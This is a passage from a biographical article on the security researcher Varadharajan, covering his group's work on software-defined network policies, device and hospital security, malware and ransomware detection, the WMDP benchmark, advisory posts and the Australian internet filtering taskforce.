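| 100 | 4,934 |
| 200 | 4,872 |
| 300 | 4,806 |
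| 400 | 4,724 |
| 500 | 4,611 |

With 500 rules, the controller set up 7.4 percent fewer routes. The first hundred rules reduced the rate by 46 routes a second and the fifth hundred by 113, so the slowdown grew faster than the number of rules. The test stopped at 500 rules, and a large organisation could easily need more. A later analysis by members of the group, which the University of Newcastle dates to February 2019, found that rapid changes in the network or a surge of attacks could seriously slow this kind of system.

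A controller without the checks also sets up routes for attackers. The policy program limits how many requests each machine can make. If a controller can handle 1,000 requests a second and serves ten switches with ten machines each, each switch is allowed 100 requests a second and each machine ten. When one machine flooded the test network, a rule that blocked it cut the rate of new routes by more than 99 percent.

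### Connected devices and hospital equipment

The same approach suits devices too simple to protect themselves, such as cheap sensors that may have no room for security software, because the network can still limit what they connect to. In 2019 the group published a design that admits only authenticated devices and then applies detailed rules to their traffic. A 2022 design adds a "digital twin", a software copy of each device's state, which the network uses to monitor the device and automate its security updates. By 2023 the group had also brought trust enhanced security into the switches.

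One of the first hospital applications, in 2017, tracked patients who tend to wander, such as some people with dementia. The patients wear small devices that connect to the hospital's wireless network, and a program on the controller follows their location and deals with attacks on the network. Later work covered heart monitors, brain monitors and infusion pumps. In 2023, Karmakar spent four weeks at the University of Murcia in Spain working on a system that detects an infected device and warns the others.

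A related problem in factories and power stations is that control computers have to use sensor readings that an attacker might want to steal. The University of Newcastle describes designs in which the computer works on encrypted readings, using Paillier's method, which allows numbers to be added without decrypting them. For example, with n = 15 and without the random factor that hides the message in real use, 2 is encrypted as 1 + 2 × 15 = 31 and 3 as 1 + 3 × 15 = 46. Their product is 1,426, which leaves a remainder of 76 when divided by 15² = 225. Since 76 = 1 + 5 × 15, it decrypts to 5, the sum of 2 and 3.

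The method needs whole numbers, so the system has to round its readings and still keep the machinery stable. A 2021 paper used the method to divide electricity production among generators. His Macquarie profile lists 76 citations for that paper and between four and eight for each of the other four recent papers.

### Malware detection

Antivirus software traditionally looks for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. Attackers can evade a signature by altering the program slightly. *Malytics* (Yousefi-Azar, Hamey and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a neural network trained to recognise malware from the general make-up of a file. Varadharajan was a co-author, and the lead author was a doctoral student at Macquarie.

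Malytics reads a file without running it and counts how often each pair of neighbouring bytes occurs. It reduces the counts for the 65,536 possible pairs to 1,024 numbers. To get each number, it gives every pair a random plus or minus sign and adds up the signed counts. With only three pairs, counts of 5, 2 and 1 and signs of plus, minus and plus would give 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. A slightly altered copy of the file with counts of 5, 2 and 2 would give 5, so similar files get similar numbers.

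Malytics then measures how close the file is to each file in its training data and combines these similarities into a verdict. A formula gives the best weights in one calculation, whereas most neural networks need many rounds of adjustment. Reading files this way is fast, but it has trouble with malware whose code is heavily disguised.

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of malware that the detector catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Malytics scored 97.21 percent on Android files and 99.45 percent on Windows files.

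The Android F1 score comes from a test in which about a fifth of the apps were malware, with a precision of 98.91 percent and a recall of 95.58 percent. When half the apps were malware, the score was 95.96 percent. Malware would be much rarer in an app store, which would lower the F1 score considerably. The precision and recall imply about 53 false alarms among 20,255 clean apps, or 0.26 percent. The published table gives 2.6 percent, which is inconsistent with the other figures and probably has a misplaced decimal point. If only 100 out of 100,000 apps were malicious, the same detector would catch about 96 of them and raise about 260 false alarms, giving an F1 score of about 42 percent.

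A harder test used Windows malware collected about a year after the training data. Malytics caught 95.5 percent of it, about one percentage point less than the best of the commercial products, which were up to date. It missed 10.6 percent of Android malware from families that were not in its training data. Yousefi-Azar and colleagues counted a file as malware if at least one of 19 antivirus companies had flagged it, so some of those files may have been harmless.

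None of these tests involved an attacker trying to fool the detector. In *Towards a Robust Classifier*, Asadi and Varadharajan (2019) tested a neural-network malware detector against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a machine-learning system misclassifies them. These raised the share of malware the detector missed from 8.16 to 78.24 percent.

### Ransomware in several hospitals

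Attackers use ransomware to lock a victim's files and demand payment. A hospital can train a detector on traffic from attacks it has suffered, but the next attack may be of a type the hospital has never seen. Hospitals could pool their records, but these can reveal patients' data and the layout of the network. *FedDICE* (Thapa, Karmakar and colleagues, 2021), another paper Varadharajan co-authored, tested a way to share what the detectors learn without sharing the records.

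They use federated learning, in which each hospital trains a model on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a central server. The server averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and sends the result back for another round. If a parameter is 0.6 at a hospital with 40,000 samples and 0.3 at another with 20,000, the shared value is 0.5.

The data came from a test network that imitated a clinical environment. Of the 150,540 traffic samples, 100,000 were clean. The rest came from four types of ransomware: 25,000 from WannaCry and 24,170 from PowerGhost, but only 981 from Petya and 389 from BadRabbit.

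Thapa and colleagues first gave each of four simulated hospitals data on only one type of ransomware. A simple model trained on WannaCry detected 99 percent of PowerGhost samples but missed every sample of Petya and BadRabbit. A model trained on BadRabbit missed more than 99 percent of WannaCry samples.

The four hospitals' shared model was 99.77 percent accurate, against 99.98 percent for a model trained on pooled data. Thapa and colleagues concluded that federated learning performs as well as pooling. The accuracies are close, but the shared model missed 0.69 percent of the ransomware samples, or about 70 of 10,110, while the pooled model missed 0.04 percent. Only 276 of the samples were from Petya and BadRabbit. The published results do not break the misses down by type, so the shared model could have missed up to about a quarter of the samples from those two.

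Protecting privacy also slowed training, with the simple model taking 28 times as long as it did on pooled data. The experiment assumed that all the hospitals had the same kind of network and that none would send in a false model to sabotage the others, assumptions that may not hold for real hospitals.

To stop an attack from spreading, FedDICE uses the policy system from the SDN research. When the model classifies traffic as ransomware, the controller drops it and disconnects the device that sent it. The group tested this by replaying recorded WannaCry traffic on a small simulated network. In a real hospital, a false alarm could disconnect an infusion pump, but the shared model's accuracy implies that nearly all its errors were missed attacks, not false alarms. The paper won the best paper award at the 2021 QShine networking conference.

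Researchers were still developing this approach in 2025 and 2026. *Federated Cyber Defense* (2025) reports that sharing models made ransomware detection 9 percent more accurate, in relative terms, than training on one server's data, and about as accurate as training on pooled data. *AdaFedXplain* (2026) describes a system that chooses which participants to include during training and shows which features led to each verdict. It reached an F1 score of 99.64 percent and outperformed the standard averaging method. Malytics and FedDICE had already scored about as high on their own data, so such scores are weak evidence of progress. Tests on unfamiliar networks and against attackers who adapt would provide stronger evidence.

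### Recent work and the end of the chair

Varadharajan's research also touched on the dangers of AI models themselves. He and Tupakula are among the many co-authors of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which tests language models for knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, the test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The two Newcastle researchers probably worked on the cybersecurity part.

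The project also developed a method of "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping its general abilities. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that unlearning cannot be a complete solution, especially where the same knowledge has both good and bad uses. Cybersecurity knowledge usually has both, because repairing a flaw requires understanding how an attacker would exploit it.

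Macquarie lists his current interests as AI and cyber security, machine-learning security, autonomous systems, space, connected devices, mobile networks and malware. No paper by him from 2025 or 2026 is known. The newest paper on his Macquarie profile is from December 2023, but the recent papers there all have co-authors with Macquarie connections, so the list may leave out other work.

Since the chair ended in August 2025, his honorary professorship has been in the University of Newcastle's School of Information and Physical Sciences.

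## Advisory posts, editorial work, honours and public statements

Varadharajan advised companies and governments throughout his time in Australia. Most of this advice was private, so its effects are harder to check than his membership of advisory bodies.

### Company boards

Varadharajan advised the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, the group behind the trusted computing chip. Its members included Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and Intel, and it later became the Trusted Computing Group.

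His best documented company post was on Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing Academic Advisory Board. His Macquarie University profile dates his membership from 2002 to 2014 and says that Microsoft selected him as one of the "top 10 people in the world" in his field, in an announcement by Bill Gates in July 2002. Microsoft's own announcements confirm the membership but not the ranking. Gates announced the board that month, but Microsoft's *Bill Gates Highlights Academic Collaboration as Key to Future Innovation* (2002) names no members. Microsoft (2003) listed him among 19 members, without ranking them, when the board first met in February 2003. Microsoft (2008) still listed him among 17 members, along with 11 others from the original board. Only the Macquarie profile gives the end date of 2014.

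In Microsoft's *Forming a “Think Tank” on Trustworthy Computing* (2003), David Ladd of Microsoft Research said he expected the board to meet twice a year. The agenda for the first two-day meeting included the security of Windows, Internet Explorer and Office, and a design for a secure PC that Microsoft was developing with Intel. Ladd said the company would turn the board's comments into a list of actions, but would follow its recommendations only as far as they suited Microsoft's business. The board therefore gave Varadharajan a regular chance to influence Microsoft's security policy.

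He also sat on two boards at SAP, the German business software company. According to the University of Newcastle's *ACSRC Research Highlights 2011*, he joined its security advisory board in January 2011, alongside professors from Stanford, Berkeley and ETH Zurich, and its research advisory board that August.

### Government posts

From 2008 to 2013 Varadharajan belonged to the IT security group that advised Australia's communications minister on strategy and priorities. In 2011 and 2012 he also advised Hamadoun Touré, the head of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. He sat on the New South Wales government's ICT advisory panel in 2014 and 2015.

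In 2015 he joined a working group in the office of Australia's Chief Scientist that drew up research priorities for cyber security. The University of Newcastle says the ARC adopted them as national priorities. If so, this may have been his most influential government post, because such priorities can affect which projects get funding.

Some of Varadharajan's advisory titles sound more important than the posts were. His Newcastle profile mentions a "Prime Ministerial Cyber Security Task Force", which he joined in May 2015. According to the centre's bulletin for that year, NASSCOM, the Indian technology industry's trade association, created the task force on the recommendation of India's prime minister. Macquarie lists him as a member of the New South Wales Board of Studies, which ran the state's school curriculum and exams, but the 2011 bulletin places him on the board's exam committee for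 one subject, software design and development.

### The internet filtering taskforce

Varadharajan led an Australian Computer Society taskforce on internet filtering. The society, a professional body for people who work in computing, set it up to review the government's proposals and help form its own policy, according to iTnews' *New task force to examine ISP level content filtering*. On his staff page at the University of Newcastle, Varadharajan wrongly describes it as "a government taskforce to create internet-filtering techniques" for blocking obscene and violent sites.

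Stephen Conroy, the communications minister, announced in May 2008 that every internet provider would have to filter its customers' web traffic. The main target was child abuse material, but the plan also covered extreme violence and detailed instructions for crime, drug use or terrorism.

The taskforce published *Technical Observations on ISP Based Filtering of the Internet* in October 2009. One method it examined was blocking all traffic to a listed IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. This is fast, but many websites can share one address, so blocking one site may block the others. A provider can also give a false answer when a customer's computer looks up a listed site's address, which blocks every page on that site.

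Blocking a single page takes more work because the provider has to pass requests through a proxy, an intermediate computer that reads the full web address. A hybrid system reduces this work by sending the proxy only requests for IP addresses that host something on the list. But if a very popular site has even one listed page, all requests to that site go through the proxy. The government later considered exempting high-traffic sites such as YouTube if their owners removed the banned material or blocked Australian access to it themselves.

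All these methods depend on a list that someone has to keep up to date. A site that changes its name, or a copy of it at another address, can get through until someone adds it to the list. Encryption can stop a proxy from reading a request, and some services bypass the proxy. Filters can also block too much. *The Rudd-Conroy national plan to filter the Australian Internet* (2009), a North Coast Voices blog post hostile to the plan, highlighted the taskforce's warning that filters might block sites such as Wikipedia and Facebook, where many users' pages share the same basic address.

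Lohman (2009) reported in *ACS* that the taskforce thought a small provider might be able to filter without slowing its customers down much, but that a broken filter could interrupt their service. A large provider would need extra equipment to prevent such interruptions if it filtered at the centre of its network, and dozens of machines if it filtered at the points where customers connect.

The taskforce concluded that no single method could block illegal material accurately all the time. Filtering could make people less likely to come across such material by accident, but it was no substitute for education and parental supervision. Kumar Parakala, the society's president, added that filtering alone was unlikely to have much effect on people who deliberately looked for or distributed illegal material.

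The taskforce therefore asked the government to say what the filter was for. Preventing accidental viewing, prosecuting offenders and deterring deliberate users would need different methods. Blocking a page may protect a child who clicks on the wrong link, but it does not identify the person who put the material there.

Varadharajan's own comments were mostly about who would control the blacklist. In Technology Decisions' *Creation of oversighting system proposed by ACS to address cybercrime* (2009), he called for "clear and transparent criteria" that would apply equally online and offline. He wanted an independent body to audit the list every year and hear appeals. He also wanted the government to work with ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, to stop sites with illegal material from getting or keeping a name or address.

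Journalists disagreed about whether the findings helped the government. Lohman's article led with the risk of slower and more expensive internet access, but Winterford (2009) wrote in iTnews that the society had given filtering a technical "green light", with a list of concerns. In OpenNet Initiative's *ACS Filter Report Just What Conroy Needs* (2009), the journalist Stilgherrian called the report "a handy weapon" for Conroy and argued that the dispute was political, not technical. The findings supported both readings, because the taskforce thought that filtering could do a limited job, with drawbacks.

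The taskforce's report went to the minister the same month, according to the University of Newcastle's *ACSRC Research Highlights 2009*. In December the government released the results of its own trial. Lohman (2009), in *Mandatory ISP-Level Filtering report released*, wrote that a technically competent user could get around the filters, as the taskforce had warned. But providers that filtered only the government's blacklist had no noticeable loss of speed, so the taskforce's concern about slow connections mattered less for a short list.

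The government still announced that it would legislate. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Prohibitions online* describes nine measures the government proposed to make the scheme more accountable, including a way to challenge blocking decisions and an annual review by an independent expert. These are close to what Varadharajan had asked for, but there is no known evidence that they came from his taskforce.

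Conroy put the plan on hold in July 2010 while the government reviewed its rules for classifying films, games and other media. That September, Varadharajan and Alana Maurushat of the University of New South Wales gave a talk on whether filtering could lead to deep packet inspection, in which a provider examines the contents of internet traffic as well as its destination.

The government finally dropped the filter in November 2012. Mcguirk (2012), in *Australia abandons mandatory Internet filter plan*, reported that the opposition and the Greens, a key government ally, were both against the filter, and that the opposition said it had no hope of passing parliament. Providers would instead block about 1,400 child abuse sites on a list kept by Interpol. iTnews' *Australia's mandatory ISP filtering plan axed* quotes Conroy as saying that the largest providers had received notices requiring them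 to block the sites under existing law, so blocking was still compulsory for them. He expected the blocks to cover more than 90 percent of Australian internet users.

The taskforce thought filtering could help only with preventing accidental exposure, and a short list like this suits that purpose. It is hard to tell how well it worked. Telstra, Australia's largest telephone company, was already using the Interpol list in 2011 and redirected more than 84,000 requests in three and a half months, but that figure does not separate accidental from deliberate requests.

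### Advice to parliaments

In June 2009 Varadharajan wrote to a federal parliamentary inquiry into cybercrime, and he appeared before the committee that October. In Varadharajan (2009), *Submission for Cyber Crime Inquiry*, he argued that the main danger came from connections between systems. A hospital or transport network combines many technologies, often under different owners with different rules, and malicious software can spread from one to another. He gave the example of a power cut in Sydney in March 2009, which stopped traffic signals, trapped workers in lifts and closed the stock exchange. The cause was accidental, but he thought an attacker could do similar damage.

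Varadharajan mainly recommended that the government have a single organisation to coordinate security across departments and be accountable for the results. He also asked for scholarships, public awareness campaigns and schemes that would let security specialists move between industry, universities and government.

He wanted a national research programme on the security of large systems, including cloud computing, mobile networks and trusted computing. He did not want it to concentrate on "esoteric cryptographic algorithms per se", because there were already several to choose from. The proposal was far removed from his doctoral work, which was on encryption with matrices. He had an interest in the outcome, though that does not make his advice wrong. His group at Macquarie worked in most of the areas he proposed, as he told the committee. He also recommended expanding research schemes run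 by the prime minister's department and a defence agency, and Macquarie lists grants to him from both the department and defence agencies.

He later made a joint submission on the 2014 data retention bill, which required telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for two years. The Parliament of Australia's *List of Submissions and Exhibits* names his co-authors as John Selby and Yvette Blount, both from Macquarie's business faculty. In 2020 he sent the federal government a submission on its new cyber security strategy, and that October he gave evidence to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry into the state government's cyber security. The University of Newcastle describes the inquiry's purpose but not his recommendations.

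### Journals, fellowships and awards

Varadharajan served on the editorial boards of several leading security journals, including *ACM Transactions on Information and System Security* (TISSEC), *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* (TDSC) and *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* (TIFS). TIFS also published some of his group's work, including the 2018 paper on policies for software-defined networks, which was among the journal's 25 most downloaded articles in 2019.

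From 2011 to 2013 he was on the ARC's College of Experts, whose members assess research grant applications and recommend which to fund. His panel covered engineering, mathematics and informatics.

Most of his fellowships are senior grades of membership in professional bodies, awarded for experience and standing rather than to fund research. In the UK he is a fellow of the British Computer Society, the Institution of Electrical Engineers (now the Institution of Engineering and Technology), the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications and the Chartered Institute of Information Security. He is also a fellow of Engineers Australia, the Australian Computer Society and India's Institution of Electronics and Telecommunication Engineers.

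Varadharajan held a Mercator Fellowship at the Technical University of Darmstadt in 2016–17. The German Research Foundation, Germany's main public funder of research, uses these fellowships to bring researchers from abroad into projects it supports. The fellowship probably grew out of his group's work on trusted sensor networks with Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, which began in 2009, when Sadeghi was at Bochum. Sadeghi later moved to Darmstadt and co-wrote the TrustLite paper on protecting small devices.

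In 2017 Varadharajan received the Mahatma Gandhi Pravasi Samman award for his work in cyber security. "Pravasi" refers to people living abroad. The award is separate from the Pravasi Bharatiya Samman, the Indian government's honour for Indians overseas.

### Public statements and AI

Varadharajan often explained security problems on local and national radio. In 2020 he discussed the risks of the QR codes that Australians scanned for Covid contact tracing. In September 2022 he talked about the data breach at Optus, which had helped fund Macquarie's cyber security hub. In February 2024 he discussed doxing, the publication of someone's private details without consent, and the difficulty of writing a law against it.

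Online fraud was a regular theme. In December 2022 he wrote an opinion piece about Christmas scams for the Newcastle Herald, and in November 2023 he wrote a short article on AI and scams. According to his research centre's summary of the article, he argued that AI and social media can give scammers an advantage, pointed to the "staggering" losses of recent years and suggested precautions.

He spoke about AI to several professional audiences in 2023. In June he was on a panel about ChatGPT and cyber security at a Sydney conference of the Australian Information Security Association. In October he gave a talk on AI and security to more than 80 people at a valuation conference, many of them from banks and other lenders. Later that month he talked with staff of the New South Wales Electoral Commission about the effect of generative AI on future threats. The centre's summaries give the topics of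 these talks but not his conclusions.

In 2021, Varadharajan gave a keynote at an IEEE conference on the security and resilience of autonomous systems, such as drones that operate without constant human control. He spoke on a similar subject at a defence computing meeting in Adelaide in May 2023.

Varadharajan asks on his Newcastle staff page, "How can we trust technology and the decisions made by technology?" He answers that the only way to really trust it is to make sure it has no bugs or flaws. Hardly any large system could meet that standard. His work on trust enhanced security is more practical, because it assumes that some devices will misbehave.
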